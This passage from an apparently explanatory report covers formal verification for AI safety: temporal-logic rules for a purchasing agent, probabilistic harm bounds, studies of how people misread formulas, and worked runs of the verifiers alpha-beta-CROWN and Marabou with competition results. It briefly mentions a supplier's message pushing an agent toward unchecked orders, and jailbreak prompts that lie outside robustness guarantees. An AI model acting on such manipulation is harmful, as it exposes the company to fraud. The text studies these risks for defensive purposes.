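| pay | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| approve, pay | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| approve, pay, pay | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| approve, pay, approve, pay | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| approve, approve, pay, pay | accepts | accepts | rejects |
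| approve and pay in the same step | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The last two rows raise questions for the company. If a manager approves two invoices in the morning and the agent pays both in the afternoon, the repaired formula rejects the second payment. To match payments with approvals, the specification needs separate facts for each invoice, such as `pay17` and `approved17`. The formula also doesn't specify the payment amount or who may approve the payment.

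Some tools support only future-time operators. In those tools, (¬pay W approved) ∧ G(pay → X(¬pay W approved)) expresses nearly the same requirement, but it allows an approval and a payment in the same step.

### Formulas that hold because nothing happens

The company may also want a reply to every request:

G(request → F grant)

If no request ever comes, the "if" part is false at every step, so the formula is true. Logicians call this vacuous truth. If a mistake in the model stops the request form from ever submitting, the model checker will report that every request gets a grant.

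One way to detect this is to check the stronger formula G ¬request. If the model satisfies that too, the first result was vacuous. Similar checks exist for signal temporal logic (STL), which describes measured quantities such as speed or distance over time. *STLSat* (2026) mentions earlier work that reduced vacuity and redundancy checks in STL to checking whether any signal can satisfy a given formula.

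The formula is weak even when there are requests. A single grant can satisfy three requests, and the grant may take ten years. No log of past events can prove a violation, because the grant might still arrive at the next step.

LTLf, a version of the logic for finite traces, fits an agent whose sessions end. In LTLf, the grant must come before the session ends. Other formulas also change meaning. For example, G(X a) requires every step to have a next step, so no finite trace can satisfy it.

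### A limit on the probability of harm

Nobody can rule out every harm completely, so a specification may limit its probability instead. In probabilistic temporal logic,

P≤0.001[F≤100 harm]

means that the probability of harm within 100 steps is at most 0.001. If each step independently causes harm with probability 0.00001, the probability of at least one harm in n steps is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

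For 100 steps this is 0.0009995, just within the limit, but for 200 steps it is 0.001998, which exceeds it. The number of steps therefore matters as much as the limit. An agent that takes one step a minute could pass this check and still have a 99.5 per cent chance of causing harm within a year.

This calculation gives every step the same risk, but an agent chooses its actions, and some are riskier than others. Suppose the probability of harm from an order is 0.000005 if the purchasing agent checks the supplier first and 0.00002 if it skips the check. In testing, the agent skips one check in ten, so the probability of harm over 100 steps is about 0.00065, which meets the limit. If it always skipped the check, that probability would be 0.001998.

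A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The bound must hold for the worst policy because the company does not know which one the agent will follow. Retraining could change its behaviour, and so could a message from a supplier who profits from unchecked orders. If engineers verify only the policy they saw in testing, their guarantee does not extend to any other.

A model checker can find the worst case without trying every policy. Even in this example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose between two actions over 100 steps. The checker works backwards. For each state with one step remaining, it finds the action most likely to lead to harm. It then uses those results to find the worst action with two steps remaining, and so on up to 100.

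If the worst policy breaks the limit, engineers can restrict the agent's choices. A guard that allows at most 33 unchecked orders in 100 steps would be enough here, because

67 × 0.000005 + 33 × 0.00002 = 0.000995.

Like the guard on the water tank, it works however the agent makes its decisions.

An agent that makes the world safer can still fail an absolute limit on the probability of harm. Suppose a power grid has a 0.003 probability of a blackout if nobody intervenes, and an AI controller lowers this to 0.002. The controller fails a limit of 0.001 even though it prevents a third of the blackouts. Another specification, which Ammann gives as an example, is an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. If that means the increase in probability, the controller passes because it lowers the probability.

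The relative form requires the world model to predict what would have happened without the agent, which nobody can observe once the agent has acted. The choice of baseline also matters, because if "doing nothing" means that a self-driving car stops steering on a motorway, almost any driving looks safe by comparison. Small increases in risk can also add up, since twenty agents that each add 0.001 could together add as much as 0.02. Ammann leaves the acceptable level of risk to the people it affects, and wants methods that help them deliberate about it.

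### How often people misread formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-year study of misconceptions about LTL. The study began after two researchers at Brown University heard a roboticist introduce LTL with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. In the first round, 90 students on a logic course wrote and answered questions, and the researchers used the answers to identify likely misconceptions. They then tested 57 more students, 29 researchers with some experience of LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated between LTL and English in both directions, and judged whether traces satisfied formulas. Most questions were about a panel with three coloured lights.

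Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later collected over 3,000 answers from other groups for *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. The groups included people at a symposium on LTLf, students on a course that used it, and students new to temporal logic. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers for each group.

| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
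|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 23 | 47 |
| 29 researchers | 15 | 28 |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 24 | 47 |
| 24 people from the symposium | 20 | 34 |
| 22 and 18 students on the LTLf course, in two years | 16 and 16 | 21 and 25 |
| 31 and 24 newcomers, in two surveys | 48 and 39 | 66 and 63 |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. Every group did worse at writing formulas than at reading them. The students on the LTLf course had just had lectures and homework on the subject, and their low error rates suggest that recent practice helps.

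In the first study, the most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out G. Without it, the repaired approval rule becomes pay → Y(¬pay S approved), which constrains only the first step, so the agent could pay without approval from the second step on. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud also confused U with W when they translated formulas into English. Someone with this misconception could write ¬pay U approved and believe it permits an agent that never gets approval.

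Some wrong answers came from ambiguous English. Greenman and colleagues used "will turn on" to mean that the blue light would be on now or later. Some students also required it to be off at the start, which the researchers considered a reasonable reading.

The team later turned its list of misconceptions into a free online tutor. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 254 users had answered 2,261 multiple-choice questions and got 23 per cent of them wrong. A missing G was again the most common problem.

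Someone who reviews a specification must consider every behaviour it permits and judge whether any is dangerous. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well 62 adults could do this, some from formal methods groups and the rest from a general pool of volunteers. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with an STL specification for the blue team's plans. The participant had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

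On average they got 45 per cent right, where guessing at random among the three answers would get a third. They did better when the specification was valid, but were wrong more often than right when it allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Missing a way to lose is the worst kind of mistake in a safety review, because the reviewer then approves a specification that permits the failure.

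Replacing the symbols with English or arranging the formula as a decision tree made no significant difference. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. The task was new to all the participants, and the researchers do not apply the 45 per cent figure to real reviews. Still, they looked at 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable or made similar claims, and none had tested this on people other than the authors.

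### Language models as translators

AI systems can now do some of the translation. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested six language models on 15 requirements. On average, a first attempt was correct about 75 per cent of the time. All six models always translated two of the requirements correctly, but the success rate for another requirement was 17 per cent, and only two models produced a correct formula for it in five attempts.

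The difficulty seems to depend more on the formula's structure than on the sentence's length. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that models failed more often when the correct formula was larger or had more deeply nested temporal operators. Sentence length was a less consistent predictor. A short rule like the one about approval may therefore still be hard to translate, because its correct formula nests S inside Y inside G.

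The choice of model also matters, especially for a robot that cannot depend on an internet connection. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) reports that only large, cloud-based general-purpose models reached usable accuracy without further training. It used two such models for comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

All these scores depend on a reference answer, and sometimes the requirement itself is flawed. *LTLGuard* (2026) describes a benchmark sentence that read "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". The researchers could not work out what it meant, even with the reference formula.

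A company with a new rule has no reference formula. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that this is the main obstacle to making AI-written software reliable. Intent formalisation is the automatic translation of what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check, which can range from a few tests to a complete logical description. For example, a user who asks a program to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 may want 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4, and skill in logic can't settle which, since only the user knows.

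Lahiri therefore wants to learn as much as possible from each question to the user. One system, TiCoder, generates several candidate programs, looks for an input for which their outputs differ, and prompts the user to pick the right output. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the developers only had to judge examples, which is much easier than reading a formula.

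### Checking a specification before proving anything

The same method works for temporal logic. A manager can choose between `¬pay W approved` and the repaired formula just by saying whether the trace `approve, pay, pay` is acceptable.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, automate the search for such traces. Their program keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the user's answers so far. It picks two that differ, finds a trace that one accepts and the other rejects, and asks the user to label it. Each answer eliminates at least one formula. One of their examples is a robot that must deliver each object before it picks up another:

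G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))

This is nearly the reverse of the approval rule, because it looks forward from each pickup rather than back from each payment. The program found the formula after 20 labelled traces, or 16 when the user also gave a hint in ordinary language. Across 36 target formulas, it needed an average of fewer than seven questions beyond an initial ten traces.

A simulated user gave all the answers and never mislabelled a trace. One wrong label from a real user would eliminate the correct formula. The correct formula must also be on the list, so if it exceeds the size limit, the user may get a simpler formula that happens to fit the labels.

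Example traces help experts too. *STL Debugger*, a tool described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), takes a formula and generates a signal that satisfies it, so the user can check whether the formula means what they intended. The researchers, who have backgrounds in logic, found it useful when writing formulas for dangerous traffic situations.

Mutation means making small, deliberate changes to see whether the specification detects them. Lahiri describes a version for programs in which a good specification should accept correct outputs and reject altered ones. This test showed that a specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong", would always accept an empty list.

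For the purchasing agent, one can alter the good trace "approve, pay" in three ways: remove the approval, reverse the order, or repeat the payment. The formula ¬pay W approved rejects the first two altered traces but wrongly accepts the third. The repaired formula rejects all three.

One can also mutate the formula. Prasad and colleagues use rules based on known misconceptions, such as deleting G or replacing it with F, to generate wrong answers for their tutor. The same rules could help a reviewer. If a changed formula gives the same results as the original on every example trace, the examples do not test that part of the formula. Deleting Y from the approval rule, for instance, gives

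G(pay → (¬pay S approved)).

At a step where the agent pays, the inner formula is true only if the approval comes at that same step. The changed rule therefore rejects the most ordinary trace, in which the agent gets approval at one step and pays at the next.

A second reader can translate the formula back into English without seeing the original sentence. The surveys support this practice, since people made far fewer mistakes translating from formulas to English. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses one language model to translate the formula into English and another to compare the result with the original instruction, scoring how well the logic, timing and overall meaning match.

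Back-translation can miss differences between formulas that translate into the same English. For example, ¬pay U approved and ¬pay W approved can both become "no payment until approval", which would match the original sentence. Asking the reader what happens if approval never comes can help reveal the difference.

Because reviewers tend to call specifications valid, the wording of the question also matters. Siu and colleagues propose asking reviewers to pick the valid specification from several, instead of judging one on its own. They also suggest showing example behaviours next to the formula. Their experiment did not test either idea. Another option is to ask reviewers for a trace that the formula accepts but shouldn't, because that question implies there is a fault to find.

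### Whether harm in the physical world can be specified

Even a formula that matches everyone's intentions depends on its basic facts being correct. `pay` and `approved` are fairly reliable because payment software can record both, but they can still be wrong, for example if a thief uses a manager's password to give approval. `harm` is much harder, since somebody has to define it and then estimate how likely each action is to cause it.

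Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that nobody will be able to do either for the most serious threats in the near future. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as the model matches it. The critics cite the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check it for internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely or that a transistor would not fail.

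Biology is harder still. The critics say that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 researchers could simulate about 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. Even a perfect simulation would need detailed measurements of a real body to start from. A chatbot's developers don't know who will read an answer or what the reader will do with it, and a true statement can mislead people when someone repeats it out of context.

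The critics accept that AI will help with proofs, but doubt that it will help as much with models and measurements. They also note that a buyer who receives a proof about a machine cannot easily confirm that the proof describes the machine in front of them.

Defenders reply that much of this criticism is aimed at a proposal nobody made, to prove that every DNA sequence is harmless. They want narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, or AI hardware that provably stops working outside an agreed area. Proving these claims does not require simulating the human body. A model also doesn't have to predict everything accurately if it errs on the side of caution. For example, the model for the water tank's controller can give an upper limit on the level without capturing the exact shape of the waves.

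Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit, and that applies here too. But an explicit assumption can still be wrong, and a precise number such as 0.001 may make readers trust it more than they should.

Ammann's plan partly accommodates the critics' objections. It starts with cybersecurity, where much of the system is software that researchers can describe exactly. It also includes run-time monitors of the kind that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. For complex scientific models, Ammann accepts that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

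The narrower claims answer the critics better, but they cover much less. A list of known pathogens offers no protection against a new one, and new ones are among the threats that worry people most. The purchasing agent has the same limitation on a smaller scale. A proof can show that it never pays without approval, but if a manager approves a fraudulent invoice, the agent will pay it without violating any formula in this section.

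## Running the neural network verifiers alpha-beta-CROWN and Marabou

The approval rule in the previous section restricts what a purchasing agent does but not how it decides. A neural network verifier tries to prove that the network making the decision satisfies a given property for every input in a chosen region.

Alpha-beta-CROWN and Marabou are two well-known verifiers. Alpha-beta-CROWN, from Huan Zhang's group at the University of Illinois, calculates bounds on what a network can output. Marabou, whose developers include Clark Barrett of Stanford University, grew out of SMT solving and searches for a counterexample.

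### Bounding a network with two neurons

A very small network is enough to show how the bounds work:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the claim is that y ≤ 0.6. This is true because y is 0 when x is negative, rises with x until both reach 0.5, and then stays at 0.5. Nobody can see such a bound from the formula for a network with thousands of neurons, so the verifier has to work it out from the network's parts.

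The simplest method computes the range of each part separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. The largest difference these ranges allow is 1 − 0, so y ≤ 1. This bound is valid but too loose to prove the claim, because it combines the first term at x = 1 with the second term at some x below 0.5. The compact proofs lost accuracy in the same way, because they minimised two functions separately.

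Linear bounds avoid some of this loss by keeping x in the formula. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points, which is (x + 1)/2. The second term has a minus sign, so it needs a line from below. Any line α(x − 0.5) with α between 0 and 1 will do. Therefore

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − α)x + 0.5 + 0.5α.

With α = 0, the right side can reach 1, which is no better than before, and with α = 1 it can reach 1.5. The best choice is α = 0.5, because x then cancels and leaves y ≤ 0.75, a bound still above 0.6.

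The verifier now splits the problem at x = 0. If x is between −1 and 0, both ReLUs output 0, so y = 0. If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is exactly x, and choosing α = 1 for the other term gives

y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Both halves satisfy the claim, so the verifier has proved it.

### What α and β stand for

The α in the tool's name refers to these slopes. A large network has many ReLUs whose input can be positive or negative, and the verifier adjusts their slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. A badly chosen slope makes the bound looser, but the bound is still valid.

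Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that the verifier handles several layers by starting at the output and working backwards, replacing each ReLU with a line above or below it, until the bound depends only on the network's inputs. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

The β deals with splits on neurons inside the network. Suppose the verifier had split on the second ReLU instead, and take the branch where x ≥ 0.5. The second term is now exactly x − 0.5. If the verifier keeps the old line above the first ReLU,

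y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (x − 0.5) = 1 − 0.5x.

Over the whole range from −1 to 1, this reaches 1.5 at x = −1, which is outside the branch. With a single input, the verifier could shorten the range. In a deep network, the inputs that make a hidden neuron positive can form a complicated shape, so the verifier instead adds a term β(x − 0.5), with β at least 0. This term is never negative inside the branch, so the bound stays valid there. With β = 0.5, x cancels again and the bound falls to 0.75.

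The other branch also gives 0.75 this way, so this split doesn't prove the claim without further work, whereas the split at x = 0 proved it immediately. When there are hundreds of neurons to split on, poor choices can use up all the available time.

### How Marabou searches

Like other SMT solvers, Marabou looks for a counterexample, here an input with y > 0.6. It treats the outputs of the two ReLUs as unknowns, a and b, and first solves the linear part of the problem.

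It might return x = 0.4, a = 0.7 and b = 0, which satisfies every linear constraint and gives y = 0.7. But ReLU(0.4) is 0.4, not 0.7, so this isn't a real counterexample.

Marabou then splits the first ReLU into its two cases. If x ≤ 0, then a = 0 and y cannot be positive. If x ≥ 0, then a = x, and since b is at least x − 0.5, y is at most 0.5. Neither case allows y > 0.6, so no counterexample exists and the claim holds.

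Given enough time and memory, both tools can settle any question about a ReLU network, at least in exact arithmetic. The difficulty is the number of cases, since a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. The two approaches have also become more similar. Marabou computes bounds to rule out cases early, and alpha-beta-CROWN uses an exact solver on some small networks.

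### A run from start to finish

It makes sense to begin with a network whose answer is known. In the Python interface that Li and colleagues describe, the example above looks like this, leaving out the import lines:

```python
class TwoNeurons(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return torch.relu(x) - torch.relu(x - 0.5)

x, y = input_vars(1), output_vars(1)
solver = ABCrownSolver(TwoNeurons(), x, y)
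question = IOConstraints(
    input_vars=x, output_vars=y,
    input_constraints=(x >= -1.0) & (x <= 1.0),
    output_constraints=(y[0] < 0.6))
print(solver.verify(constraints=question).status)
```

The status should be `verified`. The interface accepts only `<` and `>` for outputs, so the code proves y < 0.6, which is slightly stronger than the original claim.

ACAS Xu is the field's standard example of a more realistic problem. It consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score. MathWorks provides a worked example that runs alpha-beta-CROWN on these networks from MATLAB.

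The user first exports the network to ONNX, a file format that most verifiers can read. Exporting can change the network, so it is worth running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs.

The property goes into a second file, in a format called VNN-LIB. One ACAS Xu property concerns another aircraft that is far away and much slower. It requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay at or below 1,500. The main lines are:

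```
(assert (>= X_0 0.6))      ; distance
(assert (>= X_3 0.45))     ; own speed
(assert (<= X_4 -0.45))    ; other aircraft's speed
(assert (>= Y_0 3.9911))   ; score for "clear of conflict"
```

A complete file also declares the variables and gives both limits for every input. The last line looks backwards because a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, here a score that is too high. The property holds if no input satisfies the file's constraints. The Python interface instead takes the property itself, so someone who switches between the two can easily check the opposite of what they intended.

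The numbers look odd because the network was trained on scaled inputs. To convert the plane's own speed of 1,145 feet per second, the user subtracts 650 and divides by 1,100, which gives 0.45. If the user forgets to scale the speed and writes 1145, the verifier will analyse planes that fly at more than a million feet per second. It may well prove something about them, and the user won't be able to tell from the verdict that the input was wrong. The user can quickly catch the mistake by applying the same scaling to a few familiar situations and checking that they fall inside the region.

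The next settings control bounds and splits. For a network with only five inputs, splitting the input region usually works well. The simplest rule halves the longest side. A better rule multiplies each side's length by how strongly that input affects the bound, then splits the side with the largest product. If one side has length 0.2 and coefficient 10, and another has length 1 and coefficient 0.5, the products are 2 and 0.5, so the verifier should split the shorter side. Image networks have thousands of inputs, so verifiers normally split on neurons instead.

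The user also sets a time limit, which is 360 seconds by default in Li and colleagues' interface. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of subregions at once, but each takes up memory, so a large network may need smaller batches. Setting the iteration limit to one turns off splitting, which for the two-neuron network would leave the bound at 0.75 at best and the claim unproved.

First, alpha-beta-CROWN searches for a counterexample using the network's gradients. If it finds none, it computes bounds without splitting, and only then starts to split. It returns one of three verdicts.

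| Verdict | Meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Verified (`unsat` in the competition's terms) | The tool found a proof for the whole region | Check the region, the scaling and the direction of the property |
| Falsified (`sat`) | The tool found an input that violates the property | Run that input through the original network |
| Unknown | The tool reached a limit first | Find out whether the property is false or the bounds are too loose |

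### The expertise that decides success

Exporting the network and configuring the verifier are ordinary programming tasks that AI coding agents can probably do. The harder decisions require someone who understands both the network and the verifier.

One of these is how to change a network that the verifier can't handle. Alpha-beta-CROWN supports many common operations, including convolutions, softmax and trigonometric functions, but many problems still need adapting. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes several examples. For a benchmark with image transformers, the designers replaced one kind of normalisation layer with another and used fewer layers and attention heads. For a database index that originally used one network to choose between others, the designers trained a single larger network instead.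 In each case the proof applies to the replacement network, so someone has to judge whether that network is close enough to the system people care about.

A property that gets an "unknown" verdict may be true or false. Before any split, the proven upper bound on the two-neuron network's output is 0.75, which proves neither y ≤ 0.6 nor y ≤ 0.4. The first claim is true but needs a split to prove it, while the second is false because x = 0.45 gives y = 0.45. An engineer can compare the highest output found by testing with the lowest proven upper bound. If the threshold lies between them, the question is still open, and it helps to check whether the gap narrows as the verifier splits further.

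Some properties fail however much the verifier splits the problem, because they are false at some points. To prove that a controller brings a system to rest, engineers often look for an energy-like quantity that falls at every step. At the resting point the quantity is already 0 and cannot fall, so a strict inequality is false there. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance or leave out a small area around the point. They also warn that the quantity may fall throughout the region that matters but not in the corners of the box around it. Rewriting the property as "either the state is outside the region, or the quantity falls" solves this. Making these changes takes knowledge of control theory as well as of the tool.

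Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Bounds computed by alpha-beta-CROWN are differentiable, so training can tighten them directly. However, *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which this kind of training greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. How hard a network is to verify depends on its weights as well as the function they compute. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network to give the same outputs but have more neurons whose sign is uncertain. On the competition's benchmark of these rewritten networks and their originals, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 78 per cent of the problems and the next best tool 35 per cent.

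Engineers should check a counterexample in the software that will run the network. The competition's judges run each one through a standard ONNX program and ignore the verifier's reported output. Engineers should also convert the input back to its original units and ask whether it could occur. If a counterexample puts two aircraft in an impossible position, this suggests that the input region is too large, and the network may be fine.

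### What the 2025 competition found

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. The 2025 edition had 25 benchmarks, of which 16 counted towards the main ranking. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers then scaled the results so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100, for a maximum of 1,600. Marabou did not compete, although its team had contributed a benchmark.

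Kaulen and colleagues scored everything under two rules. The exact rule required a counterexample to violate the property when the judges ran it. The other allowed a tolerance of one millionth, because some counterexamples worked on one machine and narrowly failed on another.

| Tool | Score, exact rule | Score, with tolerance | Errors, exact rule | Errors, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
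| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

The errors include counterexamples that a tool claimed but did not supply. Alpha-beta-CROWN won clearly under both rules, though its team had proposed seven of the 25 benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and others never finished.

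On one benchmark of 200 questions about image classifiers, NNV reported proofs for 190 and alpha-beta-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two must have contradicted each other at least 19 times. The exact rule penalised neither tool, and NNV came first. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong and its score fell from 100 to 0.

SobolBox made the most errors because it samples inputs instead of proving anything about all of them. Its developer describes its "unsat" answers as unsound. On a benchmark about sentences, it reported 795 of the 1,080 properties as true, but alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples to 647.

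The 2026 competition was due to present its results in Lisbon in July (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*), so the 2025 scores may already be out of date.

### How far this is from a language model

The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Dolcetti and colleagues note that language models can have hundreds of billions, more than a thousand times as many.

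Even this comparison makes the verifiers look more capable than they are, because a problem's difficulty depends on more than the number of parameters. Some of the VGGNet16 problems allowed changes to just one pixel. The competition's image transformers, which are closer in design to language models, had at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 62.5 per cent of the transformer problems, each of which allowed every colour value to change by at most 1/255 of its range.

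The sentence benchmark, an example of current work on language, covers medical queries and questions about whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The designers reworded each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained the resulting lists. The verifiers check whether the small network classifies the whole box correctly, but they never analyse the language model. A counterexample may be a list that no sentence produces, so the many failures on this benchmark do not show that the small network would fail as often in practice.

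### Why a "proved" verdict can be wrong

Verifiers usually reason about real numbers, but computers run networks with rounded ones. For example, a network might add 16,777,216 to its input and then subtract the same number. In exact arithmetic, the output equals the input, so a verifier could prove that an input between 0.9 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.9. But standard 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart, so the computer rounds the sum down to 16,777,216 and outputs 0.

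Few developers would train a network like this, but an attacker could build one. In ordinary networks the errors are smaller, but they can still matter when a property holds only narrowly. They also vary between machines, which may add the same numbers in a different order. The verifier's own calculations are rounded too, so a bound it reports as 0.6 might really be slightly higher. Some tools, including PyRAT, are designed to account for this. Users can also prove a stricter property, such as y ≤ 0.59 when they need y ≤ 0.6, but they must then know that the rounding error is smaller than 0.01.

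Bugs are the other main cause of false proofs. A false proof can go unnoticed more easily than a false counterexample, which is easy to expose by running the network on it. In the competition, a false proof earned 10 points unless another tool found a counterexample.

Two benchmarks test verifiers on problems whose answers are known in advance. For one of them, SAT ReLU, the designer turned 100 logical formulas, half of which have a solution, into networks. The networks must force each input to be 0 or 1, which ReLUs can do. For example, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA got all 100 right, while SobolBox made 33 errors.

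SoundnessBench is a harder test, with 50 problems. Each has a counterexample hidden from the usual gradient-based search, so any reported proof is wrong. NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of the problems and CORA for 18, although both had perfect results on SAT ReLU. Alpha-beta-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but the team behind it also designed the benchmark.

### Certificates from Marabou

Marabou can go further and produce a certificate with its verdict. For the two-neuron network, the certificate would record the split at x = 0 and a short contradiction for each case:

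If x ≤ 0: y > 0.6, but y = 0 − b and b ≥ 0, so 0.6 < 0.

If x ≥ 0: y > 0.6, but y = x − b and b ≥ x − 0.5, so 0.6 < 0.5.

Each contradiction comes from multiplying some of the inequalities by suitable numbers and adding them up. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such numbers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Marabou has to find the splits and the numbers, which can take a long search. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility, do the multiplications and additions in exact fractions, and confirm that each resulting inequality is false. It can therefore be much simpler than the verifier, and simple enough to prove correct in a proof assistant.

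Certificates grow with the number of cases in a proof, so a proof with a million cases needs a million contradictions. Producing them also slows the verifier down. Kaulen and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require certificates for every claimed proof, which would expose errors like those on SoundnessBench without anyone having to find a counterexample. Such a certificate still applies only to the exact-arithmetic network in the file, so it would not detect a scaling mistake, a faulty export or the rounding problem above.

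### What robustness contributes to AI safety

Most of the competition's image benchmarks are about local robustness, the property that the earlier Lean theorem expressed for a single linear layer. It is useful where small disturbances are a real threat, such as sensor noise or deliberate changes to an image. But a network can be robust and still give the wrong answer, and each proof covers only one image and small changes to it. Those changes can be tiny, as in one benchmark for indoor robots that considers camera movements of around ten micrometres.

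Local robustness helps even less against the misuse of language models. Someone who persuades a chatbot to give dangerous instructions usually writes a prompt far outside any small region around a harmless one. Robustness also does not address a model that pursues the wrong goal, since the model could pursue that goal consistently across nearby inputs.

Verifiers contribute more when the property covers every situation a small controller can meet. For a network that controls the water tank from the first section, one such property is the original guard, which with a ten-second interval and a limit of 100 cm becomes

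flow(x) ≤ (100 − x)/10 for every level x from 0 to 100.

A network that adds 1 cm per second at 94 cm violates this, because the guard allows only 0.6. If a verifier proves the property, the earlier one-line argument shows that the tank never overflows, even without a separate guard to block the network's choices.

The competition includes harder problems of this type. One benchmark, cersyve, tests whether safety conditions hold across the whole range of states for nine control tasks. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 12 problems in the benchmark, but the networks had at most about 4,000 parameters and the systems had between two and six state variables. In another benchmark, the designers replaced a drone's equations of motion with a small neural network so that every part of the problem would use ReLUs. Any proof of the drone's stability therefore also depends on that network's accuracy.

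## Fermat's Last Theorem and the skills of formalising mathematics

Marabou's certificates let a small program check the result of a search too long for a person to follow. In August 2026 AI agents used Lean similarly, on a far larger scale, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising such a proof means rewriting it so that a proof assistant can check every step, and mathematicians expected this to take years.

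Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024 and has £1 million over five years from a British research council. On 4 September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that Claude had formalised a proof in 11 days.

### What Buzzard's contributors had to know

A large formalisation usually starts with a blueprint, which Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of the proof that shows every statement and how the statements depend on one another. The blueprint for the first phase of Buzzard's project is 86 pages long. Volunteers can take a single goal from a blueprint without understanding the rest. In a similar project on the prime number theorem, some volunteers were software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend.

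One of the easiest steps towards Fermat's Last Theorem shows what such a goal involves. Every n above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, so it is enough to prove the theorem for those exponents. If n = k·m, then aⁿ = (aᵏ)ᵐ, so any solution for n would also give a solution for m. In Lean, with Mathlib:

```lean
theorem from_factor {k m : ℕ}
    (h : ∀ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → a ^ m + b ^ m ≠ c ^ m) :
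    ∀ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c →
      a ^ (k * m) + b ^ (k * m) ≠ c ^ (k * m) := by
  intro a b c ha hb hc
  rw [pow_mul, pow_mul, pow_mul]
  exact h (a ^ k) (b ^ k) (c ^ k) (pow_pos ha k) (pow_pos hb k) (pow_pos hc k)
```

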